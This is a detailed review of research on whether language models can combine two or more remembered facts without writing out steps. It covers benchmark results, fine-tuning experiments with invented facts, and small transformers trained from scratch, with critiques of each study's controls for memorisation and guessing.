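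Guessing probably contributed little to these results, since the answers vary so much. Greenblatt points out that Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that should be reasonably good at guessing, scored very low.

Remembered links between facts are harder to rule out. Another question asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the United States. Any encyclopedia article about that state is likely to give both its place in the order of admission and its motto, so a co-occurrence filter would probably remove the question. A separate score for questions that join unrelated facts would be more informative than the overall score.

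The three-hop results are some evidence that the models aren't just remembering answers. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of these questions right with filler and 18% without, and Claude Opus 4 got 7% and 5%. One question that Gemini answered correctly starts from Alexander Pushkin's age at death, uses that number to pick out a US state, and asks for the state's flower. It's hard to imagine a document that would teach a model to associate Pushkin with that flower.

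Older models did about as badly on Greenblatt's questions (9.7% for GPT-4) as on SOCRATES (7.6% for GPT-4o). The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, but it suggests that Greenblatt's questions aren't far easier. If so, most of the rise to 46% is due to changes in the models, either in how many facts they know or in how well they combine them.

Greenblatt also tried a question from a prediction market that the researcher Leo Gao set up in January 2023. Traders were betting on whether, by 2026, a language model could add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without writing any steps. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The task in a harder version is to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without,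 and Opus 4.5 never did.

A correct answer to one famous question is poor evidence of reasoning, even if the model gives it repeatedly. These questions had been public for almost three years, so a model could have seen people discuss them. On a set of similar questions Greenblatt generated, Gemini scored 36% on the harder type, less than half its score on the original question. Greenblatt thinks the cube makes the original easier than most, and that Gemini may have been a bit lucky.

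*ImplicitHop* controls for remembered answers differently, by discarding a chain of facts if Wikidata, a public database of facts, directly links any two entities that are not neighbours in the chain, or if one entity's name contains the name of a later one. This is much weaker than searching documents. The paper's own example of a two-hop question is the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. Wikidata has no direct link between the film and 1946, but almost any biography of Steven Spielberg mentions both. The scores of 37–64% on two-fact chains may therefore include many remembered answers. Guessing is less of a worry, because the models scored only 2–6% on chains of six facts. Those chains are probably too long for the models to follow from memory, but their final relations come from the same list as those of the two-fact chains.

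The newest results come from Subramani's small study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026. Subramani wrote 24 new questions, so that the model could not have seen them, and asked both Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each question at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every reply. Four of the questions involve a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and ask which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. They differ in how they identify the capital. The simplest names it as Belgrade. The second describes it as the last capital down the Danube, the third replaces the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth replaces Ulm with the city of Einstein's birth.

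| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The series is a partial check on guessing. All four questions have the same answer, so a model that guessed from their shared wording should do about equally well on each. Astra's accuracy fell as the chain got longer, which suggests it was following at least part of the chain.

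Astra could still have skipped some steps. Few international airports bear an inventor's name, so a model might get to the right inventor without identifying the capital. Surnames also vary little in length, so only a handful of elements are likely answers, and Sol's 30% on the Belgrade question could be mostly guesswork. Testing both models on a prompt without the capital would help to show how much of each score came from guessing. Subramani accepts that Astra may have skipped steps, though he thinks this unlikely for most of the questions, and says the study was not systematic.

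Subramani suspects that Astra improved because it is a looped transformer, which sends the text through some of its layers more than once. This would give the model several chances to look up a fact before it answers. In an article from the same month, Raschka treats reports about Astra's architecture as rumours.

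## Teaching a model invented facts and asking what follows

No co-occurrence filter can prove that a model never read a page linking a question's head and answer entities. A tester can avoid this problem by inventing facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model can learn these facts only from the tester, who fine-tunes it on them in separate documents and then asks which city Russ's spouse was born in. If the model answers many such questions correctly without writing intermediate steps, it must be combining the facts.

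Inventing the facts also makes it easier to account for lucky guesses. If the tester pairs people and cities at random, the question contains no hint of the right city, and the chance of guessing it is easy to calculate. The drawback is that the model learns these facts during brief fine-tuning, whereas it saw most of the real facts it knows many times in pretraining. A failure may therefore result more from how the model learned the facts than from an inability to combine facts.

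### Two invented facts

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) built a test of this kind from 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. Each name had to be a single token for Llama 3, so that the model would produce the whole answer in one forward pass. As a result, most of the names are ordinary English words.

For 450 of the triplets, the training data contained four items: a question about each of the two facts, the two-hop question with a written-out answer, and the two-hop question with an immediate answer. For the other 243, it contained only the two single-fact questions. Each item came in 30 different wordings, which gives the number of training items:

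(450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 2,286 × 30 = 68,580

The 450 triplets contain practised facts, which appeared in training both on their own and inside two-hop examples. These examples were meant to encourage the model to learn a general way of combining facts. But a model could also memorise the 450 answers, so the test used only the other 243 triplets.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models this way: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly. On its own this means little, because the recall questions were the same ones the models had trained on, and a model could pass by reproducing a sentence. It is more convincing that the models did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they wrote out their steps, since they had to use both facts to answer a new question. (Oddly, GPT-4o did worse at this than the smaller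 GPT-4o-mini, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works.)

Without written steps, none of the four models scored better than chance, even though the test was fairly generous. The prompt included 20 solved examples, and the open-weight models could choose only from the list of valid answers, so they couldn't fail by adding an explanation or writing a city's name in an unexpected form.

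### Loss against random answers

Accuracy can miss a weak ability because it counts only the model's top choice. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the correct answer, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. The loss is zero when p is 1 and rises as p falls.

Suppose a model is choosing among 243 cities and gives each the same probability. Its loss is ln 243, or about 5.5. If training makes the right city five times as likely, the loss falls to about 3.9, but accuracy may still be zero if the model always gives some other city a higher probability.

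Balesni and colleagues estimated the loss of a model that can't match answers to questions by shuffling the answers among the test questions and measuring the loss on the mismatched pairs. This is a better baseline than assuming every answer is equally likely, because some answers may be more common than others. A model that has learned only how common each answer is will have the same average loss on the correct and shuffled pairs, since both contain the same answers. A model with a lower loss on the correct pairs has learned something about which answer goes with which question.

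For Llama and Qwen, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so neither model showed any sign of even a slight preference for the right city. This is stronger evidence of failure than an accuracy of zero. OpenAI's service did not allow the same measurement on its models.

When Balesni and colleagues removed the written-out two-hop examples, or all the two-hop examples, from the training data, Llama still performed at chance without written steps. The removals only made it worse at answering with written steps.

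### Layer order and the bridge entity

One possible explanation is that the model stores the facts in the wrong order. A forward pass can't go back to a lower layer, so if the marriage is stored in block 20 and the birthplace in block 10, the model retrieves "Hay" too late to look up the city.

If a model stored facts in random blocks, the marriage would come before the birthplace about half the time. Two-hop accuracy should therefore be around 50% if storage order were the only obstacle. Balesni and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because a model may store some facts in more than one place. If it kept two copies of each fact in random blocks, for example, the lookup would fail only when both copies of the birthplace came before both copies of the marriage. That happens in one case in six, so accuracy should be about 83%. Actual accuracy was near zero, so storage order can't be the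 only obstacle.

Balesni and colleagues also tried to make Llama store the marriages in earlier layers than the birthplaces, the order in which a two-hop question needs them. They trained it on the marriages while updating only layers 0–12, then on the birthplaces while updating only layers 12–24, and then on the two-hop examples while updating all layers. They ran the sequence twice because a model that trains on one kind of data at a time tends to forget the others. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written steps, so the experiment is an imperfect test of whether storage order matters.

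Another intervention trained Llama to work out the bridge entity internally. For example, when the phrase "Russ's spouse" described the bridge entity, Hay, training added a penalty whenever the hidden state after block 10, at the last token of that phrase, did not match "Hay". In one version, the researchers read the hidden state with the logit lens. In another, they compared it with the vector that represents "Hay" when the name is part of the input.

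The penalty fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on the test questions, and accuracy without written steps did not improve. Llama had evidently memorised which name to produce for each training question without learning to find a person's spouse in general. The model never found the bridge entity on the test questions, so the experiment can't show whether finding it would have been enough. Balesni and colleagues point out that the penalty also did not encourage the model to use the bridge entity for a second lookup.

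### Facts that share a document

Llama did much better when each training document contained both facts, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." The rest of the procedure was the same, but the model now answered some test questions correctly without written steps.

This may not be two-hop reasoning, though. When the model learns to predict "Showing" here, "Russ" is already in the context, so it can learn that "Showing" tends to follow "Russ". This direct link between the head and answer entities is the kind of shortcut that invented facts were meant to rule out. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation. If the facts are in separate documents, "Russ" predicts only "Hay", so no such link can form.

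Real documents seldom put two related facts in consecutive sentences, so Balesni and colleagues also tried separating them. Adding a few details about the couple, such as their heights and a shared love of climbing, made little difference. In other documents, they listed several people's spouses first and then the spouses' birthplaces. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance with three other couples, and fell to chance with ten, although the loss on correct answers was still lower than on random ones. Accuracy would fall in this way if the model was linking names directly to cities, because each name then comes before many different cities. But it might also fall if the model was combining the two facts, so the results don't show which it was doing.

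Llama also had some success without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts, along with those from ten other triplets in random order. Attention can then reach both facts directly, so the model doesn't have to recall anything. This at least shows that neither the odd names nor the form of the question made the task impossible for Llama.

### One invented fact and one real one

In 2024, Balesni and colleagues concluded that models could combine only facts they had already seen together. They named this failure after the reversal curse, an earlier finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. As further evidence, they tested nine leading models on real facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models got every question wrong in more than half of the question categories, even though they knew the facts involved. Balesni and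 colleagues suspected that in the other categories, the two facts had often appeared together in pretraining.

A further experiment overturned that conclusion, and by 2025 the paper had a new title, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. In this experiment, only one of the two facts was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on the model's earlier training for the fact that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked for the creator or release year of Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language, without naming it.

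The experiment used 17 datasets like this one, each with around 20 invented facts, and covered 63 types of two-hop question. The training data contained only the invented facts, with no two-hop examples. Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without writing out intermediate steps, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, and its loss on the correct answers was well below its loss on random answers.

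Llama's 20% two-hop accuracy looks better after accounting for the facts it didn't know. Its accuracy on the real single facts puts a rough ceiling of 65% on its two-hop accuracy, and it reached 31% of that ceiling (20/65). That figure is only an estimate of how often it combined facts it knew, because results varied a lot between types of question, and an average over all of them can't show whether the correct two-hop answers were about the same entities as the correct single-fact answers.

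Using real entities still allows some shortcuts, so Balesni and colleagues' claim that shortcuts could not have produced this result is slightly too strong. One of the invented relations is country of birth, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might guess Finland from the name alone. Shuffling the answers wouldn't expose this, because the guess depends on the question. A better check is to ask the model the two-hop questions before fine-tuning, when it can only guess. Hints like this are much less plausible for most of the other relations, such as favourite programming language.

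The description of the prompts also leaves a small doubt. According to the paper's appendix, all the fine-tuning experiments used 20 solved examples drawn from the training data. If so, most of a dataset's 20 or so invented facts would have been in the prompt, and the model would not have had to recall them. The description may apply only to the larger datasets, but anyone repeating the experiment should check that the examples contain none of the tested facts. The prompts are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Feng and colleagues had already got models to combine an invented fact with a real one in a similar setup.

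It is still unclear why models can make the deduction when one fact is invented but not when both are. The experiments also differed in their training settings, but preliminary tests indicated that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain the difference in results. One possible explanation comes from *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, which found evidence that a model has to learn each fact twice before it can combine facts without written steps.

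A model's failure to combine two invented facts is weak evidence about what it can do with facts from pretraining. The same small Llama model scored near zero with two invented facts and about 20% when one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining. The positive result comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model. The invented fact also came first in the chain in every dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could start from a real fact and go on to an invented one.

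### Relations between invented symbols

Shaki and colleagues changed much less of the model. They added new tokens to its vocabulary and trained only their embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens as input to the network. If the model can then work out relations it wasn't trained on between the new tokens, it must be using abilities it already had, together with whatever information the new vectors contain.

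One experiment puts ten new tokens in order, v1 < v2 < … < v10. The model trains on yes-or-no questions about neighbouring tokens, such as whether v1 is smaller than v2, until it gets them all right. It is then tested on tokens further apart, such as whether v1 is smaller than v5. Some questions are in the negative ("Is it wrong that…"), so that the right answer isn't always the same word. Shaki and colleagues ran similar tests for equality and for proper subsets, and repeated each experiment ten times from different random starting vectors.

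Llama 3 8B appeared to succeed at the basic version because every statement in its training data had been true, and it had learned to treat any statement about the new tokens as true. It scored 97–99% on questions about tokens further apart, but Shaki and colleagues' baseline, which gives each answer as often as it was correct in training, would have scored 100%. When they reversed the training pairs, asking for example whether v2 is smaller than v1, Llama scored 1%.

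They therefore added false statements, which brought Llama's average score across all the tests to 65%, against 49% for the baseline. Mistral 7B scored 60%. The scores are the probability the model gave to the right answer, divided by the total probability it gave to "yes" and "no", rather than the share of questions it answered correctly. A model that couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones would score about 50%. The table gives Llama's scores by the number of links between the two tokens.

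| Links between the tokens | Smaller than | Equal to | Proper subset of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 57% | 66% |
| 3 | 55% | 55% | 63% |
| 4 | 61% | 45% | 68% |
| 5 | 65% | – | – |
| 6 | 65% | – | – |
| 7 | 76% | – | – |
| 8 | 90% | – | – |
| 9 | 90% | – | – |

For "smaller than", Llama did best on the longest chains. It may have learned a rough position for each token, which would make v1 and v10 easy to compare because they are far apart, and neighbours easy to confuse. People comparing numbers show the same pattern. When Shaki and colleagues plotted the trained vectors, the tokens lay in order along a curve, much as the model's vectors for the numbers 1 to 100 do. If Llama were recalling the links one at a time, longer chains should be harder, since each extra link adds a chance of error.

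In the final version of the paper, Shaki and colleagues conclude that the core of the reasoning happens during training. Each training question moves the vectors a little, and by the end they encode the overall order, so a question about v1 and v10 takes one comparison no matter how many links separate them. This is an example of the possibility Evans raised in the 2023 talk, that a model may combine its premises before anyone asks the question.

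One reason for caution is that the orderly curve appeared only when Shaki and colleagues averaged the vectors from all ten runs, not in single runs. Another is that the false statements they added may have given away some of the answers. Their formula for these statements covers pairs at any distance, so the training data could have included the statement that v5 is not smaller than v1. The model could then work out that v1 is smaller than v5 without a chain of links, because one of any two different items in such an order must be the smaller. A stricter test would leave both directions of every tested pair out of the training data.

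Training the vectors worked better than putting the same "smaller than" statements in the prompt. When Llama was given the statements in the prompt and had to answer immediately, it scored only 37–39% on the longer chains, which is worse than guessing.

These results are consistent with the failure on spouses and birth cities, because the tasks are very different. Choosing between yes and no is much easier than naming one city out of hundreds, and most of the scores for short chains are only a little above 50%. An order is also easy to represent with vectors, because giving each item a position on a line determines every comparison. Marriages and birthplaces, such as those linking Russ, Hay and Showing, have no obvious arrangement that would do the same.

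### Choosing the training setup

A model trained on only one wording of an invented fact may learn the sentence without being able to use the fact. Its failure on the two-hop question then looks like an inability to combine facts. Training on paraphrases helps prevent this false negative, though it isn't always necessary, since Balesni and colleagues used none in the experiment with one real fact. Letting the model write out its steps when it answers the two-hop question will usually show whether it can use the facts.

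Paraphrasing can also cause a false positive. If the tester asks another language model to write varied documents about Russ, one of them may mention where Russ's spouse was born, which creates a direct link to the answer. Fixed templates, which Balesni and colleagues used, avoid this. With freely written text, the tester should search for any document that mentions both a head entity and its answer.

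The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can cause false negatives if it is too low or too high. If it is too low, the model doesn't learn the facts, but the recall questions will show this. If it is too high, fine-tuning can damage what the model learned before. This matters most when one of the facts is real, because a model that can no longer recall who created Scala will fail the two-hop question even if it is able to combine facts. The tester should therefore check the real facts again after fine-tuning.

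The settings Balesni and colleagues used for Llama are a reasonable starting point. For two invented facts, they made one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, which took about 4,300 weight updates. For one invented fact, they made 20 passes through a much smaller dataset at a learning rate about 13 times lower, which took roughly 100 updates.

The most important choice is whether to keep the two facts in separate documents. If they appear together, the model can link the head directly to the answer, which can produce a false positive. Facts from separate documents can also be combined by accident, because training software often packs several short documents into one sequence to save time. Unless the software stops attention from crossing between documents, "Russ" and "Showing" may end up in the same context.

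Strict separation can instead lead a tester to underestimate the model, because Hay appears in only two isolated facts. In pretraining, most entities appear in many documents, and related facts often appear together, so a model that fails the test may still be able to combine facts it learned that way. A tester who finds no success with two separate invented facts should repeat the test with one invented fact and one real one before concluding that the model can't do two-hop deduction.

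## Training models from scratch to find when composition appears

Balesni and colleagues chose which invented facts Llama learned, but they had no control over the trillions of tokens it had already been trained on. An experimenter who trains a model from scratch chooses all the training data, and so knows which facts appeared in two-hop examples, how often, and in which position.

These experiments are much less realistic than tests of existing models. Many of the models have around 124 million parameters, less than a three-thousandth of the largest Llama 3. Their training data usually consist of random links between meaningless symbols, and training may go through the same data hundreds or thousands of times. A success shows that a transformer can learn to combine facts from examples alone. Failures are much weaker evidence about a model trained on the web, because they show only that a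 particular network did not learn this from its particular data.

### Four kinds of test question

Suppose the training data include the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, and the test question is when Barack's wife was born. The training data never contain that question, but they may contain other two-hop examples that use one of the same facts. "Barack's wife was born in Chicago" gives the model practice with the first fact, and "Craig's sister was born in 1964" with the second.

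The test questions therefore fall into four groups, called splits. The labels below come from *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025), where I stands for "in-distribution" (practised) and O for "out-of-distribution" (seen only on its own).

| Split | First fact | Second fact | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both practised | practised | practised | Test-II |
| First only | practised | seen only on its own | Test-IO |
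| Second only | seen only on its own | practised | Test-OI |
| Neither | seen only on its own | seen only on its own | Test-OO |

The model learns every individual fact in all four cases, so a difference between the splits can't be due to missing knowledge. The 243 triplets on which Balesni and colleagues tested Llama belong to the last split.

### Generalisation long after memorisation

This work starts with an experiment by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They generated 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random relations to other entities, making 40,000 single facts. They set aside 5% of the facts to appear in training only on their own, and built two-hop examples from the other 38,000. They then trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer on all 40,000 single facts and a random selection of the two-hop examples.

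The model fitted the training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 training steps. At that point it had mostly memorised the two-hop examples, since its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had not gone above 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and accuracy on the new combinations approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this grokking, meaning generalisation that comes long after a model has fitted its training data.

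How soon this happened depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to practised single facts, which the paper calls φ. In the run just described,

φ = 273,600 / 38,000 = 7.2

A higher ratio φ made the model generalise sooner. At φ = 18, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping φ the same did not speed up generalisation, so the effect came from the mix of the data rather than the amount.

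Wang and colleagues explain this by how much the network has to store. A model that memorises must store every two-hop example as well as every single fact, which comes to 313,600 items at φ = 7.2 and 724,000 at φ = 18. Combining facts requires at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items, however many examples there are, so the difference in storage grows with φ. Weight decay, a training penalty that favours smaller weights, gradually pushes the network towards the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay made generalisation appear earlier in training.

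The set-up is far from ordinary pretraining. The 38,000 practised facts can form about 722,000 two-hop combinations, and the model saw 38% of them in training at φ = 7.2 and about 95% at φ = 18. Web text states only a tiny share of the combinations its facts allow. With batches of 512 examples, the model also went through its data more than a thousand times before it generalised well.

### Composition fails where comparison succeeds

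Wang and colleagues' model still scored zero after 2 million training steps on questions where it had not practised combining either fact with others. Neither a higher φ nor a larger model changed this. The model had learned to combine only facts it had already used in combinations.

In a second task, each single fact gives the value of an attribute, such as a person's age, and the model must again combine two facts, this time to say whether one person is younger than, older than or the same age as another. As before, the model generalised only long after memorising, but it now also succeeded on people whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison.

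Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the lookups. In a comparison, the network can look up both ages at once in the same layers, so one stored copy of each fact is enough. In a two-hop question, it can't look up Michelle's birth year until it has found Michelle, and by then the computation has reached the upper layers, which need their own copy of the second fact. Training favours storing a copy there only if the fact appears as the second hop of some training example.

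If this is right, a network that uses the same weights in its lower and upper layers should do better, because both halves share one store of facts. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share their weights with the first four. The model began to answer questions about unpractised facts, though much later than questions about practised ones.

They also tried a harder comparison in which the training data left out some people's ages. The data only compared some of these people with others whose ages it gave. When asked to compare two people of unstated age, the model scored 99.3%, against 33.3% for guessing. During training it had also inferred most of the missing ages, although no training text stated them and no test at that stage had required them.

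### Three stages of learning

Wang and colleagues' composition test covered only the first and last of the four splits. Ye and colleagues added the other two, using an eight-layer model and the same numbers of entities and facts. Their model learned in three stages. It first memorised its training data, then learned to answer new questions about two practised facts, and much later began to answer questions where only the second fact was practised. It never learned to answer questions where the second fact was unpractised, even when the first was practised. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same asymmetry.

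So the obstacle is the second hop. To confirm this, Ye and colleagues removed every training example that used certain practised facts as the second hop. The model still saw these facts on their own and as first hops, but it failed on new Test-II questions that needed them as second hops. Its accuracy on other questions did not change. Among the remaining facts, those that had appeared more often as second hops became usable sooner. "Practised" should therefore mean practised in the position where the test needs the fact.

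The first hop is easier because of the question format. In these experiments, a single-fact question consists of an entity and a relation (Barack, wife), and a two-hop question adds a second relation (Barack, wife, birth year). These models attend only to earlier tokens, so they process both questions identically up to and including "wife". Learning the single fact therefore also trains the first lookup of the two-hop question. English often uses a different word order. In "Who won the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born?", the second relation comes first, so single-fact training may not carry over as directly.

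The third stage also depends on most facts being practised. It appeared when 80% or 95% were practised, but not at 50% or 30%. It also did not appear when Ye and colleagues trained the model on two-hop examples and unpractised facts but never showed it the practised facts on their own. Their explanation is that the network has to represent Michelle the same way whichever fact led to her, and learns to do so only if most facts are practised.

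The model can reach the second stage without training on single facts. When Ye and colleagues trained it only on two-hop examples, it still learned to answer new combinations, though more slowly. In another run, they left out a few single facts but kept the two-hop examples that depended on them, and the model could then supply the missing facts. Those examples gave only the end of each chain, so the model had to infer the middle entity by working backwards.

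A larger model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, went through the same three stages, but its accuracy fluctuated a lot in the third. Chains of three facts worked only if the second and third facts had been practised. Ye and colleagues argue that their high share of practised facts resembles real pretraining, where most entities appear in richly connected text. This is plausible but untested. They describe their findings as preliminary guidance about large language models, whose knowledge is far more complex.

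### More hops need far more examples

Results are less encouraging for longer chains. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on short profiles of invented people, with sentences such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The training data also included questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", each followed directly by its answer. The test used new questions of the same length. Nearly every fact in the two-hop test had appeared in several training questions, so these results are about facts the models had already practised using.

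Models reached 100% accuracy, or close to it, on chains of two, three and four facts, but each extra fact in the chain required many more training questions. The table gives the smallest number tried that brought accuracy above 80%.

| Dataset | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 people, 10 relations | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 500 people, 20 relations | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

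With less data, the models hardly learned at all. On the larger dataset, accuracy was 6.3% with 1 million four-hop training questions and 100% with 2 million.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. The evidence for the exact shape of the curve is thin, because they tested only three numbers of hops, with a few amounts of data for each, and didn't look for the smallest amount sufficient for two hops. But a tenfold rise per hop is too large for these limitations to explain.

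Longer chains seem to need more training data because there are more ways to combine relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible pairs but 160,000 possible sequences of four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two places, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples, as few as it had needed for two hops. These chains still had four hops, so length alone doesn't explain the extra data. The models also needed a smaller share of all possible questions as chains grew longer. On the larger dataset, they trained on half of the two-hop questions, a quarter of the three-hop questions and an eighth of the four-hop questions.

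When the model learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. The total, including the shorter questions, was about 230,000. Mixing in the same shorter questions from the start did not reduce the number of four-hop questions needed. Larger models did not do much better either. On the smaller dataset, GPT-2 models with up to 774 million parameters needed the same amounts of data as the smallest model.

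Longer chains also need more layers. On the smaller dataset, a two-layer model scored 31% on two-hop questions and a three-layer model scored 96%. For four hops, three layers gave 38% and five gave 95%. Yao and colleagues back this up with a theorem. If where the model attends does not depend on the entity in the question, then for some sets of relations

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the bits of precision, d the width of the hidden states and H the number of attention heads per layer. The theorem shows that no model of fixed size can handle chains of every length. It has no practical force for short ones, though. With GPT-2's width and heads and 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't call for a second layer until chains are longer than that. The case for needing more layers at three or four hops rests on the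 experiments.

### Biographies instead of symbols

Karmim and colleagues used English biographies of their 100,000 invented people because meaningless symbols might make the task unnaturally hard. Each biography gives a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and city of work, and names one friend and one enemy. It appears in the training data in five wordings, with the facts in different orders. An example of a two-hop question is "Where was Marcus Halloway's friend born?"

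The pretraining text also contained combined facts about half of the people, the exposed group, while the rest were held out. Friends and enemies always came from the same half, so no held-out person was part of a combined fact. After pretraining, Karmim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people, then tested it on the remaining exposed people and the held-out ones.

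They compared nine formats for the extra text about exposed people. The text could be sentences or triples in RDF (Resource Description Framework), a standard notation that writes each fact as an entity, a relation and a value. It could also name the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", or leave it out, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The table gives the results for GPT-2 small.

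| Extra text about exposed people | Two-hop, exposed | Two-hop, held out | Single facts, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences, bridge left out | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Sentences, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Triples, bridge left out | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Triples, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Triples, both versions | 69% | 1% | 48% |
| Sentences, both versions | 68% | 1% | 79% |
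| Sentences and triples, both versions | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| All of the above | 71% | 1% | 80% |

Examples that name the bridge did not help on their own. Karmim and colleagues suggest that they teach direct associations. When the model reads that Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford, it can predict "Ashford" from Crane's name, so it gets no practice at finding the city without the name. (Balesni and colleagues did get some success from documents that named the bridge, but their training data also included two-hop questions answered at once.)

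The 76% may include remembered answers, since the sentence "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" already answers the two-hop question about Halloway. The paper doesn't mention holding back any combined facts for the test. These questions are therefore easier than Ye and colleagues' Test-II questions, whose answers appeared nowhere in the training data.

Another of the paper's results suggests the same thing. The best format's accuracy was 60% on questions where the model knew both single facts, compared with 76% overall. If the two figures cover the same questions, the model did better when it was missing at least one of the facts. That would be very strange if it was combining them, but it makes sense if it was recalling statements it had read.

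The failure on held-out people is better established. Some formats badly damaged the model's recall of single facts about these people, probably because biographies made up only 30% of the training mix. But with the first format, recall was 97% and two-hop accuracy was still 1%. Even on questions where the model could recall both facts about a held-out person, it got none right in any format. A Llama-style model of the same size failed in the same way.

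### Whether exposure is necessary

From these results, Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts without written steps only if its pretraining data included combined facts, and that this depends on exposure rather than size. Their evidence about size is limited. They trained GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters, and all three scored 1% on two-hop questions about held-out people, but the two larger models learned only from ordinary biographies, with no combined facts about anyone. They tested the nine formats only on models with about 124 million parameters.

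The missing experiment would train a larger model on the exposed people and test it on the held-out ones. Karmim and colleagues argue that adding parameters cannot make up for a missing training signal, and they point out that the compositionality gap persists in models with up to 175 billion parameters. But those models fail on only some of the questions whose facts they know, whereas the small models here failed on all such questions.

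The design also leaves out the most informative case, a held-out person with an exposed friend. Held-out people had only held-out friends, so neither fact in their questions had been practised. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a model might succeed in the missing case, as Llama did when Balesni and colleagues put an invented fact before a real one. If so, only the second fact has to be practised, and the person in the question need not have appeared in any combined fact.

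Even that requirement seems avoidable. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, used Wang and colleagues' method with a smaller set of 200 entities. They showed the model each individual fact a second time, with a placeholder token that put the fact in the position of the second hop, and added no new two-hop examples. An ordinary GPT-2-style model, which had scored near zero on questions where neither fact was practised, now eventually answered them all correctly.

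Leaving out parts of the recipe showed which ones the model needed. It failed when only the unpractised facts appeared in the new position, and succeeded only in part when some of them were missing from that position. Without any two-hop examples, it did not learn to combine facts at all. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts link the real two-hop examples to the new format, because they appear in both.

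This disproves the strict version of the claim, that a model can't combine a fact until it has seen that fact in a combined example. The model still needed practice at combining other facts, and it needed each fact in a suitable form. Shifting a symbol by one position has no obvious equivalent in ordinary prose, and Venuto and Venuto accept that their format may not carry over to such text.

Architecture also matters. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained looped transformers, the design that Subramani suspects in GPT-6 Astra, on data like Wang and colleagues'. A four-layer model that ran its layers only once never learned to combine unpractised facts, and neither did an ordinary eight-layer model. A four-layer model that ran its layers twice did learn, using the same data and amount of computation as the eight-layer one. In one run with four loops,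 the model learned to do this only after roughly 10,000 passes through the data, whereas memorising had taken about 100.

The claim therefore holds for small ordinary transformers trained on plainly stated facts, but not necessarily for language models in general. A current model may be able to combine two facts even if no document has ever combined them.

### Two-hop questions with the facts in the prompt

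All of these models had to recall the facts from their weights. In the short birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models*, the prompt instead contains every fact the model needs. The models tested were also trained from scratch, but at a much larger scale and on real text. The study covers 64 training runs, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web data. An 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000.

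Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which scored about 50%, did clearly better than guessing. Every other design and size stayed within five points of the guessing rate when the prompt contained no unrelated text. All the designs could look up a stated fact, scoring at least 99% when the prompt gave five people's birth years and asked for one of them. They failed when they first had to use a sentence saying that one person was born in the same year as another. Changing the wording or the kind of fact made no difference.

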